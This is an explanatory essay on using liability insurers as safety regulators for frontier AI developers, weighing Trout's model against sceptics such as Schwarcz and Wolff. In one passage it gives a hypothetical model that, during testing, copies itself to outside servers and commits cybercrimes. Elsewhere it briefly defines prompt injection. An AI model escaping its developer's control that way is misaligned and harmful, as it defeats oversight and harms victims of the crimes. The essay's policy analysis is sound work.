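# Insurers as safety regulators for advanced AI

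## How a regime works when the payer also sets the safety rules

Insurers take on the cost of accidents for people and firms in return for a regular payment called a premium. Some insurers also write safety rules for the firms they cover, send inspectors to check on them, and charge more to firms where more people get hurt. An *insurer-led prevention regime* is any arrangement in which the body that pays for harms also sets safety requirements and checks that firms meet them. In recent years legal scholars have asked whether such a regime could work for frontier developers, which are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

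Germany has run such a regime for workplace accidents since the 1880s. Commercial employers must belong to their industry's accident insurance association (*Berufsgenossenschaft*) and pay it a contribution. The contribution averaged €1.09 per €100 of wages in 2024, according to *Unfallrisiko bei der Arbeit 2024 erneut zurückgegangen* (2025), a report in the occupational medicine journal ASU. The association pays for injured workers' treatment, rehabilitation and pensions, and has a legal duty to prevent workplace accidents. The insurers' own guide, *In good hands*, presents it as an advantage that prevention and compensation come "from the same source".

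The associations' safety rules are legally binding on employers and workers. Expert committees at DGUV, the associations' national federation, draft the rules, and a government labour authority has to approve them before they take effect. The associations' inspectors may enter a workplace on their own initiative, issue orders and start proceedings for a fine. In 2024 Germany's accident insurers carried out about 480,000 inspections and raised objections in nearly 1.2 million cases, according to DGUV's *Prevention activities*.

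A case that Germany's Federal Social Court decided in 2020 shows how an association calculates a surcharge. In December 2011 a temporary agency worker was hurt in a customer's warehouse after walking into an aisle that was off limits. The agency's association spent about €37,800 on him in 2012, nearly all of it on treatment and other benefits and €351 on a pension. It then applied its surcharge formula, which DGUV's *Zur Frage der Rechtmäßigkeit eines Beitragszuschlages* (2020) sets out in full. An accident that costs more than €10,000 adds one point to the firm's total, and a new pension for such an accident adds 50. The association divides the points by the firm's contribution in units of €10,000. This agency had contributed €226,901, so its 50 points gave a score of 2.20, against an average of 0.47 for its class. Firms that score more than 200 percent above the average pay an extra 10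 percent of their contribution, so the association billed the agency €22,690.

A state court threw out the bill because it thought the formula gave arbitrary results. The Federal Social Court restored it, reasoning that the surcharge is meant to encourage prevention and can only do so if extra effort benefits the employer within a foreseeable time. DGUV's *Beitragszuschlag aufgrund von zwei Unfällen im Beitragsjahr* (2020) reports that on the same day the court upheld a 5 percent surcharge on a larger agency. In that case the judges conceded that an agency may have little say over safety on a customer's premises, but they let the association assume that the incentive works anyway.

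### Why the payer has a reason to prevent harm

Suppose a machine guard costs a factory €10,000 a year and cuts its expected injury costs (the chance of each accident times what it would cost) from €50,000 to €20,000. An uninsured owner who has to compensate injured workers would install the guard, because spending €10,000 saves an expected €30,000.

Now the owner buys full insurance for a flat premium of €55,000. The guard still costs €10,000, but the €30,000 saving goes to the insurer, so the owner has no financial reason to install it. Economists call this moral hazard, the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss.

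The insurer, though, now has the owner's lost incentive to prevent accidents, because each accident avoided saves it a claim. It can take €20,000 off the premium of any factory that has the guard. The owner then comes out €10,000 ahead after paying for the guard, and the insurer comes out €10,000 ahead after giving the discount. This works only if the insurer can tell which factories have the guard and knows what it is worth.

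*Outsourcing Regulation* (2012), by the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, makes the best-known case that insurers can often regulate safety. The Cato Institute published a shorter version, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*. Ben-Shahar and Logue argue that policyholders know which precautions they have taken but often don't know how much those precautions reduce the risk, and that an insurer with thousands of claims on file may know this better. They also argue that insurers have a competitive motive, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, lower its prices and win customers.

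In the factory example, however, the insurer only got back to where the owner would have been with no insurance at all. For insurance to make the world safer, it has to do better than that. Cristian Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives the name *net regulatory effect* to the case where an insurer's prevention work reduces harm by more than moral hazard increases it. Trout's baseline is the care a firm would take with no insurance, under the pressure of markets and the law alone. A net regulatory effect is possible only where that baseline is already too low, because an insurer cannot improve on a firm that takes the right amount of care by itself. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that sells services in this market, although research charities funded the study.)

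The textbook reason for a low baseline level of care is that a firm is judgment-proof, meaning that it has too few assets to pay for the harm it may cause. A company worth €50 million that risks a €1 billion accident can lose at most €50 million, so it takes only as much care as a loss of that size would justify. If it insured against the full €1 billion, its yearly premiums would reflect the whole expected loss, and it could lower them by being more careful. But it has little reason to buy that cover, which would mostly protect other people, so proposals to use insurers as safety regulators usually include a legal duty to insure.

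A higher policy limit (the most an insurer will pay) creates more moral hazard because the policyholder bears less of the loss. It also gives the insurer more to lose, and Trout reports from conversations in the industry that policies with limits above roughly $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention.

### What an insurer can do about risk

Ben-Shahar and Logue's catalogue of insurers' tools, with Trout's additions, runs roughly as follows:

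- Deductibles and copayments leave the policyholder to pay part of each loss. Critics object that a deductible is simply a patch of missing insurance. Trout grants them the point but thinks that even small ones change behaviour more than their size suggests.
- Risk-based premiums vary with each policyholder's estimated risk. The agency in the warehouse case paid under two risk classes, 0.77 for its own staff and temps in service jobs and 7.97 for all other temps, so a euro of wages in the second group cost it about ten times as much to insure. Its surcharge was a form of *experience rating*, which adjusts a firm's premium to its own past claims. Experience rating is of little use for disasters that almost never happen. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers US power plants, therefore bases part of its pricing on an engineering score from its inspections.
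- Monitoring ranges from devices that record how a customer drives to software that continuously scans a company's network for weaknesses.
- Conditions of cover make a precaution the price of getting a policy at all. Cyber insurers now commonly insist on multi-factor authentication, for instance.
- Insurers can refuse. They can turn a customer away, write an *exclusion* that removes one kind of loss from the policy, or reject a claim because the customer lied on the application. Baker and Swedloff (2013), in *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, treat insurers' tools as a defence against adverse selection as well as moral hazard. Adverse selection is the tendency of the riskiest customers to be the keenest buyers.
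- Some insurers coach. Pollution insurers send engineers to look at how a landfill is built, and product liability insurers review designs and warning labels.
- Insurers also pay for safety research and lobby for stricter law. American car insurers set up an institute that crash-tests vehicles, and campaigned for compulsory airbags.

A regulator who requires sprinklers has to decide whether they are worth it for everyone. An insurer can instead offer a premium discount that reflects how much sprinklers reduce the risk, and let each building owner decide whether to install them. Sprinklers then go in where they are cheap relative to the danger, which is an advantage when the insurer's prices are right.

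However, insurers can make money without pricing each customer accurately. They watch the loss ratio, claims paid divided by premiums earned, across a whole line of business. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of cyber insurance, which stays profitable even though insurers struggle to price individual customers, because rough proxies such as company size and sector work well enough on average. Premiums set that way still rise as a firm does more of the risky activity, which discourages some of it, but they do not reward a careful firm over a careless one of the same size.

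### No liability, nothing to insure

Liability insurance covers what a policyholder owes to other people. If the law does not hold the policyholder liable for a harm, its insurer pays nothing and so has nothing to gain from preventing it.

Ben-Shahar and Logue use consumer products as an example. If manufacturers owe nothing for injuries, the bills go to the victims' own health and life insurers, who do not track which power tool or ladder a customer buys and cannot charge more for the dangerous one. If manufacturers are liable, the bills go to their liability insurers, who ask about designs, quality controls and sales volumes before setting a price. So the liability rule determines which insurer has a stake in safety, and some insurers are much better placed to act on it.

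Whether liability depends on fault also matters. Under *strict liability*, a party must pay for harm it caused even if it was careful. American workers' compensation works this way, and a German association also pays injured workers without asking whether the employer was to blame, as the warehouse case shows. Under a negligence rule, the victim has to show that the injurer fell short of a reasonable standard of care. A liability insurer can then save money either by helping its customers have fewer accidents or by helping them win in court. Trout regards the second as the worst way for regulation by insurers to fail, because an insurer may help a firm hide damaging evidence, which lowers liability without reducing the harm.

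For AI, much of this law does not exist yet. California's 2025 statute on frontier AI, S.B. 53, requires large developers to report on risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) point out in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it does not focus on liability for harm, unlike a bill that the governor vetoed a year earlier. The *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they cause. In its comments on the draft, the Institute for Law & AI (2025) argued that this probably will not work without liability.

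### Three kinds of insurer

The German associations are public-law bodies. An employer cannot switch to a laxer one, and an association can fine its members as well as bill them. Unlike a commercial insurer, it cannot drop a bad risk, because the scheme is compulsory.

Competing commercial insurers, usually owned by investors, have only the power that a contract gives them. They can attach conditions to a policy or decline to write one, but a customer who dislikes the conditions can try a rival. They also have less incentive to spend money making a customer safer, because a rival can then poach that customer. Specialisation helps. American Nuclear Insurers belongs to investor-owned insurers, but it covers a single industry, keeps nuclear engineers on staff and has no competitor for the cover that US law requires.

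A *mutual* is an insurer owned by its policyholders. Any surplus goes back to them, so they profit from fewer accidents, and they have reason to monitor one another because each helps pay for the others' mistakes. US nuclear operators have one too, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. The German associations resemble mutuals because the employers in an industry share its accident costs, but the law requires those employers to belong.

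Large companies can also use a *captive*, a subsidiary that insures its parent. Google and Microsoft already have captives. If the law allows it, a captive can satisfy a legal duty to carry insurance, but it leaves no outsider with money at stake in how careful the parent is. Governments sometimes provide a *backstop*, a promise to pay for losses beyond what private insurers can bear. The United States did this for terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001, which cost insurers $32.5 billion and led many of them to stop selling terrorism cover.

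### The harms at issue

The harms that an AI insurer might have to pay for range from minor to catastrophic. A chatbot might give someone faulty advice, or a model might reproduce a copyrighted text. A more serious case is one company's coding agent introducing a bug into another's core systems and shutting down services that thousands of businesses rely on. Trout's example of a catastrophe at the developer itself is a model that, while still in testing, copies itself to outside servers and commits major cybercrimes. Still larger harms include AI-assisted bioterrorism, a financial meltdown and a lasting loss of human control. Trout notes that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost about $10 billion worldwide and that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema, imagines a system that kills a million people. It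 points out that the damages would bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible policy, so the threat of further damages would no longer deter the developer.

Almost everyone in the debate accepts that insurers have sometimes made an industry safer. They disagree about how often, and about whether the premiums, the inspections or the laws behind them were responsible. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that gets developers to reduce risk. An insurer would have to judge how safe a developer is when the technology changes every few months and the developer knows far more about it. The largest AI losses could also be *correlated*, meaning that they hit many policyholders at once and pooling does not average them out. It is unclear whether private insurers can cover such losses. Insurers may decline the role unless a government pushes them into it.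 If one does, someone has to decide who owns the insurer, who supervises it and whether developers may insure themselves instead.

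## The case for giving insurers the job

Ben-Shahar and Logue begin by arguing that governments are poorly placed to write good safety rules, which require knowing how firms behave, what a precaution costs and how much harm it prevents. In the version of their argument that the Cato Institute published, they point out that agencies often inspect only a small sample of what they regulate, and that officials' pay doesn't depend on whether a rule works. Courts learn only what the two sides in a case present. An insurer already needs the same information about firms, precautions and harm to set its prices, and it loses money if it gets them wrong, whereas an agency that sets a standard too low doesn't pay for the accidents that follow.

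Supporters also see the premium as a kind of tax. Economists have long recommended charging people for the harm they impose on others (a Pigouvian tax), but a government has to work out the rate. Under strict liability, an insurer works it out as part of its business. For example, an insurer that covers only the driver's own injuries will favour a large SUV because it protects the person inside, but a liability insurer has reason to charge more for one because it pays for the people the SUV hits.

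Another of their examples that matters a good deal for AI is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police recover a stolen car. It also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars, but the owner who buys it doesn't benefit from that, so too few people buy it. A company that insures many cars does benefit when thefts fall overall, and Ben-Shahar and Logue report that insurers' discounts for installing LoJack were often 20 percent.

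Insurers can also act as gatekeepers. Logue (2015), in *Encouraging Insurers to Regulate*, notes that most Americans can't get a mortgage without home insurance or legally drive without liability cover, and that lawyers and doctors struggle to practise without it. Refusing to insure someone in those fields is something like withholding a licence. AI developers face no comparable insurance requirement.

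In *Insuring AI*, the legal scholar Anat Lior extended the argument to AI. Most of the debate had been about which liability rule should apply when, say, a robotic security guard runs over a toddler. Lior argues that insurance should be part of the answer because insurers can influence how the firms they cover behave and can compensate victims without long disputes over blame. Lior lists moral hazard as one of the disadvantages.

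This case rests mainly on examples, and sceptics have examples of their own. Trout complains that both sides, himself included, have been content to add more, and in a December 2025 paper he proposed a model of when to expect insurers to succeed. His employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), did not fund the paper.

### Trout's two steps

The model defines the ideal level of care as the point at which one more dollar of precaution would prevent exactly one dollar of harm. Real firms usually miss this level, and Trout calls the causes distortions. He first identifies the distortions in an industry, since they determine how much an insurer could improve firms' care. He then asks whether an insurer would achieve a net regulatory effect.

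Suppose a firm should ideally spend $100 million a year on safety but spends $60 million without insurance. Insurance weakens its incentives, so spending drops to $40 million. The insurer's inspections and requirements then have to raise spending by more than $20 million for the public to be safer than it was without insurance.

Trout does not quantify any of this for real industries. He offers the model as a guide to where insurers are likely to help, then applies it to frontier developers.

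### What distorts care at frontier developers

The usual reason for compulsory insurance is that a company might be unable to pay for the harm it causes, but Trout was surprised to find that this is not the main problem with AI developers. He asked whether each developer could pay a $20 billion bill, which he takes to be about the most that any one company can insure commercially. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars in mid-2025 and could have paid, but most of the start-ups could not. The start-ups' assets were largely software, which loses value when a company fails, and staff, who leave.

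OpenAI's ability to pay for a catastrophe was harder to judge when Trout wrote. Its revenue had grown from about $200 million in 2022 to $3.7 billion in 2024, and it expected $13 billion in 2025. But it lost an estimated $5 billion in 2024, and its own projections implied a loss of up to $14 billion in 2026. Investors still valued it at $300 billion in March 2025. It could probably raise $20 billion in an ordinary month, but it is less clear that investors would lend it the money just after a catastrophe.

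Trout argues that something else is going on, because he thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash at all times, or even $80 billion. This is only an intuition, and the $20 billion figure reflects what insurers can cover rather than how much damage AI could do. No developer could pay for the damage from a disaster on the scale of the coronavirus pandemic, and ordinary insurance can't fix that because nobody sells a policy that large.

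Trout puts more weight on the race for market share. Developers have commercial reasons to fix hallucinations (false statements presented as fact), because unreliable models put customers off. But if a developer spends the same money on preventing a rare catastrophe, customers will not notice any benefit, and a rival may overtake it in the meantime. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm that mainly fears being bankrupted by a lawsuit may take too much care, while a firm that mainly fears poor profits takes too little. Start-ups are under particular pressure, because a company quickly spending its investors' money has more to fear from falling behind than from a rare accident.

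Trout's evidence that developers neglect catastrophic risks is suggestive but thin. He cites press reports of rushed safety tests, OpenAI's decision to disband its team on controlling superhuman AI, and a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning researchers said safety research should have more or much more priority. Fewer researchers chose "much more" when the question mentioned biased AI decisions as an example of the problem, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are the most neglected. But a survey of researchers' opinions doesn't show how much developers spend on safety, let alone how much they should.

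Insurance also might not slow the race. If a developer knows its expected liabilities and has the money to pay them, an accurate premium replaces them with an equal cost, and the developer faces the same choice between safety and speed as before. Trout accepts this, but he expects insurers to make a difference by other means, such as setting minimum requirements for every customer and funding safety research. An insurer can insist on these because it has no stake in which of its customers wins. Even then, he expects the result to be a minimum level of safety rather than the ideal level.

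Safety research has the same problem as LoJack. A developer pays the full cost of a new technique, and its rivals soon copy it. Suppose a $30 million project would cut expected losses by $10 million at each of five developers. None of the five would pay for it alone, but an insurer that covered all five would fund it because it would save $50 million. Trout thinks insurers could boost research on controlling untrustworthy AI systems and on testing for dangerous capabilities in this way, but he doubts that an insurer would fund a completely new way of building AI that had no bearing on its customers' existing products. The argument also depends on there being a single insurer, or close to it. If five competing insurers covered one developer each, each would save only $10 million, and none would fund the project.

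AI developers also share a reputation. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant damaged the whole US nuclear industry, including operators that had done nothing wrong. An AI developer that cuts corners likewise puts its rivals' business at risk as well as its own, and bears only part of the loss if an accident happens.

Good intentions would not solve this, because of a problem that the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the unilateralist's curse. Suppose a new kind of model is too dangerous to release, and each developer able to build one has a 5 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is safe. If ten developers judge independently, the chance that at least one of them releases it by mistake is about 40 percent.

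Trout proposes a mutual insurer, in which developers would have some say over one another's conduct. An ordinary liability insurer would address this particular problem less well, because it pays for the harm its customers do to others and would not have to compensate the rest of the industry for lost business.

The last distortion is overconfidence. Tech founders tend to be more optimistic and more willing to take risks than other people, and venture capital rewards them for it. Competition may then select the most optimistic of them. In an auction where nobody knows what the item is worth, the winner is often the bidder who overestimated its value most, which economists call the winner's curse. Trout suspects that the company most willing to build the most powerful AI first is likewise the one that most underestimates the danger. Accidents are too infrequent to correct such a mistake quickly.

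Insurers have had longer than AI firms to learn how to judge risk. They charge more when they are unsure of a risk, and European rules require them to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) apply similar reasoning to AI investment in general. They value a project at its expected return minus a penalty for uncertainty, E(X) − λσ(X), where σ measures how widely the outcomes vary and λ how much the investor minds. In a boom, firms underestimate one or both. Tomei and colleagues hope that insurers' more sober estimates would reduce some of the hype.

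Premiums could help most when developers are overconfident. Suppose a developer thinks it has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, for an expected cost of $10 million. A $20 million safeguard that halves the chance doesn't seem worth buying, since it saves only $5 million. But if an insurer puts the chance at 1 in 200 and charges $50 million, or $25 million with the safeguard, the developer saves money by installing it. A developer that shared the insurer's estimate, and could pay for the damage, would have installed it without being insured.

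This helps only if the insurer's estimate is closer to the truth than the developer's. Trout concedes that insurers also lack data on AI catastrophes. He claims only that they would examine a risk that developers are inclined to ignore.

### Why rare catastrophes that hurt outsiders

Trout sorts accidents by whether they hurt customers or outsiders, and by whether they are small and frequent or rare and very large (above $100 million).

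Customers can protect themselves by reading reviews, asking for guarantees and going elsewhere, so a developer has reason to fix its product whether or not anyone sues. The law therefore adds less here, and so does an insurer whose stake depends on the law. Business customers do find it hard to judge how safe an AI product is, and an insurer's willingness to cover it can be a useful signal. But some companies already sell that kind of cover, so Trout sees little reason to make it compulsory. He works for one of those companies, so this conclusion is not self-serving.

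Outsiders can't punish a careless firm by taking their business elsewhere, so its incentive to protect them has to come more from liability. When harms are frequent, the firm learns from repeated claims what its carelessness costs. It gets no such feedback on rare catastrophes, where Trout expects founders' overconfidence and the AI race to do the most damage. Existing insurance policies also exclude or cap most catastrophic losses, so covering them would be a significant change.

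Evidence from outside AI gives this some support. Trout reads studies of pollution insurance as showing that cover for routine emissions sometimes makes firms pollute more and at best helps a little, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks tends to reduce the harm. He also cites an experiment in which moral hazard was weaker for very unlikely losses. People may take few precautions against such losses even without insurance, so having it would make less difference to how careful they are.

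Insurers know least about catastrophic AI risks. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, Trout argues that this strengthens the case for giving them the job. An insurer facing small claims can sell cheap policies and wait for data, but one facing a possible loss in the billions has to model the risk, inspect its customers and insist on safeguards beforehand. No insurer could cover extinction, but Trout expects that some of the precautions against smaller catastrophes would also make the worst ones less likely.

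### Speed, and money at stake

Proponents also argue that insurers can keep up with AI better than legislators can. Trout, Dattani and Kvist claim in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that government rules will either be too broad or go out of date quickly, while insurers' profits depend on judging the risk correctly. (Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was then a consultant to it.) Trout also expects that insurers would stop spending money on a danger that proved exaggerated, whereas a statute stays in force until someone repeals it.

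Supporters of the idea cite historical examples. Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurance mutual in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick. Insurers later funded Underwriters' Laboratories, which tested electrical products, and in 1959 they set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars, nearly a decade before the federal government acted on car safety. Trout and colleagues say the institute contributed to a 90 percent fall in road deaths per mile driven over the twentieth century. It may well have contributed, but so did better roads, better medicine and federal regulation, and the figure doesn't show how much of the fall was due to insurers.

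Their AI example is about copyright. In late 2023 Microsoft promised to cover customers sued over the output of its AI tools, and other vendors soon needed to make similar promises to compete. Smaller vendors bought insurance so they could do so, and had to adopt the safeguards that insurers required. This was certainly faster than legislation, but it concerned a harm to customers that vendors were keen to insure against, and Trout's own model predicts little gain in such cases. The article also admits that good risk models for frontier AI do not yet exist; building them is part of AIUC's business.

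Some of this speed comes from the insurer's lack of legal power. A commercial insurer can change its terms at each renewal, and a customer who objects can leave. Germany's accident insurance associations can make rules that legally bind employers, but those rules need government approval. An AI insurer with the same authority would probably be slower than the proponents suggest.

### Room for improvement is not improvement

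The weakest link in the argument is between the two steps. Suppose Trout is right about every distortion at frontier developers. It follows that a good enough insurer could make them safer, but not that any actual insurer would. Insurers have their own version of several of the same problems:

- They race for market share as well. In a new line of business, competing insurers may deliberately underprice their policies to win customers and collect data.
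- Underwriters can be short-sighted. They have an incentive to sell policies now and leave the claims to their successors.
- Safety advice is risky for the adviser. Courts can hold an insurer liable when it takes on serious safety work for a customer, which discourages it from doing so.

Trout acknowledges all three and also expects most insurers to decline to cover a novel catastrophic risk. Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are less worried about the supply of insurance. They predict that cover for AI liability will grow much like cyber insurance, which is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. Even if they are right, a large and profitable market wouldn't show that developers had become safer.

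A single insurer for all developers would have the strongest reason to fund shared safety research, but a negligence rule could weaken that incentive. Under such a rule, courts judge a firm largely by comparing it with standard practice in its industry. Research that raised the standard would expose customers that lagged behind to liability, and the insurer would have to pay, so it might prefer the standard to stay where it is. This is one reason Trout prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the customer met the standard.

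He thinks insurers could do a lot about catastrophic AI risk if the law held developers strictly liable for it and required them to insure against it, ideally with one specialised insurer. In his view, none of that will happen by default, so legislators would have to act before anyone could benefit from insurers' greater speed.

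## The case against relying on insurers

Sceptics accept that insurers would rather pay fewer claims. They doubt that this leads insurers to make their customers much safer, and they expect AI developers to be especially hard to influence.

The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz made the general case against relying on insurers in 2022, when activists and lawmakers were proposing insurance as a remedy for police misconduct, gun violence, cyberattacks and harm from AI. They argue that most of what insurers do about risk only restores some of the care that insurance itself discouraged. They see daunting obstacles to insurance reducing risk below what it would be without insurance.

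### A rival can take the gains

Competition is one of those obstacles, as Trout explains in restating their argument. An insurer usually renews a policy every year, while a good safety measure may last much longer. Suppose an insurer could spend $10 million overhauling a developer's security and cut the developer's expected claims by $8 million a year for five years. The overhaul would be worth doing, since it would save $40 million in all. In the first year, the insurer still collects the old premium and pays out $8 million less. But at renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer the safer developer a premium $8 million lower. The first insurer has to match that or lose the customer, so it ends up $2 million worse off than if it had done nothing.

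*Dynamic Prevention in Short Term Insurance Contracts* models catastrophic losses that insurers are better than their customers at preventing. Safety improvements are permanent, and once an insurer has paid for one, the customer can demand new terms or switch insurers. Insurers in the model therefore put off investing in prevention.

Insurers can also lose the gains from prevention without losing the customer to a rival. A customer may decide it is now safe enough to go without insurance. Some prevention also benefits people whom a competitor insures. For example, a fire insurer that makes one house safer also protects the house next door. Avraham and Porat, in *The Dark Side of Insurance* (2023), go further and argue that insurers as a group profit when risks persist, which could lead them to lobby together against safer technology. Trout notes that other scholars dispute this, and that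 most of what insurers do aims to reduce risk.

Poaching is a smaller problem when the developer, rather than its insurer, pays for the overhaul. The developer can then keep the whole saving, because rival insurers will compete to offer it a premium that reflects its lower risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue's claim that competition rewards safety fits this case. But competition rewards the overhaul only if insurers can tell that it succeeded, and it doesn't settle who will pay for research into which overhauls are worth buying.

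Trout's answer is to have a single insurer, since customers would then have no rival to take the savings to. He cites a study of Swiss housing insurance as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses. He also cites kidnap insurance. Kidnappers who know that a policy will pay may demand larger ransoms and choose insured victims, and some scholars think insurers have limited this only because so few of them sell the cover.

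A single insurer for AI developers would probably need a change in the law. Trout expects one to emerge if legislators make the few leading developers buy a large amount of catastrophe cover from outside insurers. A legal requirement would also stop developers from dropping their insurance once they became safer. But a monopoly insurer doesn't lose customers when it is lazy, so it lacks the competitive pressure that Ben-Shahar and Logue rely on. Trout would prefer a mutual, whose owners at least gain directly from fewer losses.

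Supporters and critics of relying on insurers disagree less than they seem to. Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be quite effective at reducing losses. Their doubts are mainly about ordinary commercial insurers, the kind AI developers will get unless someone sets up an alternative.

### Insurers that did not monitor

Directors' and officers' insurance shows that insurers may do little even when they have a lot to lose. It pays when shareholders sue a company's managers, and nearly all such lawsuits settle within the policy limits, so these insurers have strong reason to care how their customers are run.

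For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, Baker and Griffith (2007) interviewed brokers, underwriters (the staff who decide whom to insure and at what price) and others to find out what directors' and officers' liability insurers do. They had several reasons from economic theory to expect close supervision. Monitoring would limit moral hazard. Shareholders can already spread their risk by owning many companies, so they benefit more from the insurance if it comes with supervision. And an insurer's advice ought to be credible, since the insurer pays when the advice is wrong.

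Baker and Griffith's *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* found that directors' and officers' liability insurers did almost nothing to monitor how companies were run during the life of a policy or to control legal costs once shareholders sued. Insurance Journal (2007) reported that these insurers let companies choose their own lawyers, and contrasted them with property and workers' compensation insurers, which make loss prevention a condition of cover. Baker and Griffith blame the lack of monitoring partly on managers buying the insurance for their own benefit with the company's money, which gives them little reason to choose an insurer that would supervise them closely.

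Baker and Griffith's companion paper, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007), is more favorable to insurers. It draws on interviews with 41 people in the business between late 2004 and early 2006, including 21 underwriters at 14 companies. The underwriters said they looked closely at a company before insuring it and tried to charge more if it was badly run. They cared most about "culture" and "character", which formal measures of governance tend to miss. If they succeeded, badly run companies would pay higher premiums every year, and lawsuits would keep some of their deterrent effect.

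However, insurers did not publish their prices, so Baker and Griffith could not check whether premiums followed risk. Interviews are better evidence of what underwriters try to do than of what they achieve. According to *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on Baker and Griffith's later book, the pair concluded that premiums did not vary with risk after all.

An AI insurer could easily question a developer closely before selling it a policy and then make no further checks until renewal, by which time the developer may have released several new models. The developer's executives would also choose the insurer, and might prefer one that asked few questions. Requiring developers to buy cover from a single insurer would stop them from shopping around, but it would not by itself make the insurer inspect anything.

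### Why AI makes the job harder

Schwarcz later applied the sceptical case to AI in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), written with the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff. They draw on cyber insurance, which they think has done little to make companies more secure, and argue that, with AI, each difficulty makes the next one worse.

To reward safe developers, an insurer needs to know what has gone wrong before and how often. Companies usually don't have to report AI failures and have good reasons to hide them, so the known cases are a small and unrepresentative sample. In some cases nobody will ever know that AI was involved. Schwarcz and Wolff give the example of an attacker who uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write malware to exploit it. The victim and its insurer see only the malware. Even good records go out of date as the technology changes.

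Without such records, the insurer has to judge each developer by inspecting it. That takes technical experts whom most insurers don't employ. Customers and brokers also push for quick, unobtrusive assessments, so an insurer that insists on a more thorough one may lose business to competitors.

However thoroughly insurers inspect AI developers, they need to know which safeguards to look for. Schwarcz and Wolff find little agreement on this beyond general ideas such as audits, transparency, testing and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave). They therefore expect insurers to price AI cover by a customer's size and industry, as they do with cyber cover. That pricing would not reward a developer for spending more on safety.

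The size of the possible losses also weakens the case for relying on insurers. Most companies rely on models from a few suppliers, so one serious fault could hit a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Schwarcz and Wolff predicted in 2025 that insurers would respond by excluding some AI risks and capping cover for others. Later events have supported their prediction. By April 2026, state regulators had reportedly approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damages from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026).

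When a policy excludes a loss, the insurer has no financial reason to prevent it, so a system that relies on insurers for prevention fails. Exclusions weaken liability law less, because the developer still owes the victims compensation and has no insurer to cover it. Schwarcz and Wolff reply that when insurers won't write large policies, some companies may ignore the risk altogether, even though they could be held liable.

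Schwarcz and Wolff think some AI risks are easier for insurers to assess. Crashes of self-driving cars are public and happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. For years, a few insurers have also sold guarantees that an AI system will perform a narrow task to a given standard. AI failures can also be accidental, which in theory makes them easier to predict than attacks by hackers, who change tactics when their targets improve their defenses. But Schwarcz and Wolff think AI is developing too fast for this to help insurers outside a few narrow uses. They add that AI risk is spread over many kinds of policy, including general liability, cyber and professional errors, so insurers have fewer chances to build expertise in one place.

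Trout replies that an insurer can make customers safer without pricing their risk accurately, by refusing to cover anyone who lacks a particular safeguard. For example, it could require AI vendors to defend against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that an AI system reads. The insurer would need to know only that the defence is worth having, not how much it reduces expected losses. Trout adds that even crude premiums could slow the race for market share, because they rise with a developer's volume of business.

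This approach handles the problem of pricing well, but it only partly solves the lack of agreed safeguards. An insurer that doesn't know which precautions work may demand the wrong ones, and its conditions then become paperwork that does little for safety. The approach looks most promising for everyday security, where some defences are well understood, and least promising for preventing a model from escaping its developer's control.

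Insurers can impose conditions without any change in the law, but only on companies that want insurance, and a company as rich as Alphabet can do without it. For the conditions to bind such a company, legislators would have to make cover compulsory and bar captives (insurers that companies own to cover themselves) from providing it.

Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require developers to report harms and carry out tests and audits. They admit that regulators would struggle with many of the same questions as insurers. Trout makes the same point in defence of insurers, noting that most of the relevant experts work for the developers. This weakens the argument that insurers know too little, because officials may know no more. Reporting rules would help both insurers and regulators, and Trout supports them too.

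### Fewer claims without less harm

Even if insurers could judge developers perfectly, they might still do the wrong thing, because a liability insurer pays for successful legal claims, not for harm. Suppose $1 million spent on testing a model would cut an insurer's expected payments by $3 million, and the same amount spent on lawyers would cut them by $5 million. An insurer with only $1 million to spend would hire the lawyers, although only the testing would prevent harm.

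Trout agrees with the sceptics that after a cyberattack, lawyers supplied by the insurer sometimes stop investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, in case the findings become evidence of negligence. The company may then never learn how the attackers got in. Schwarcz and Wolff expect something similar with AI, including symbolic safeguards that look good in court.

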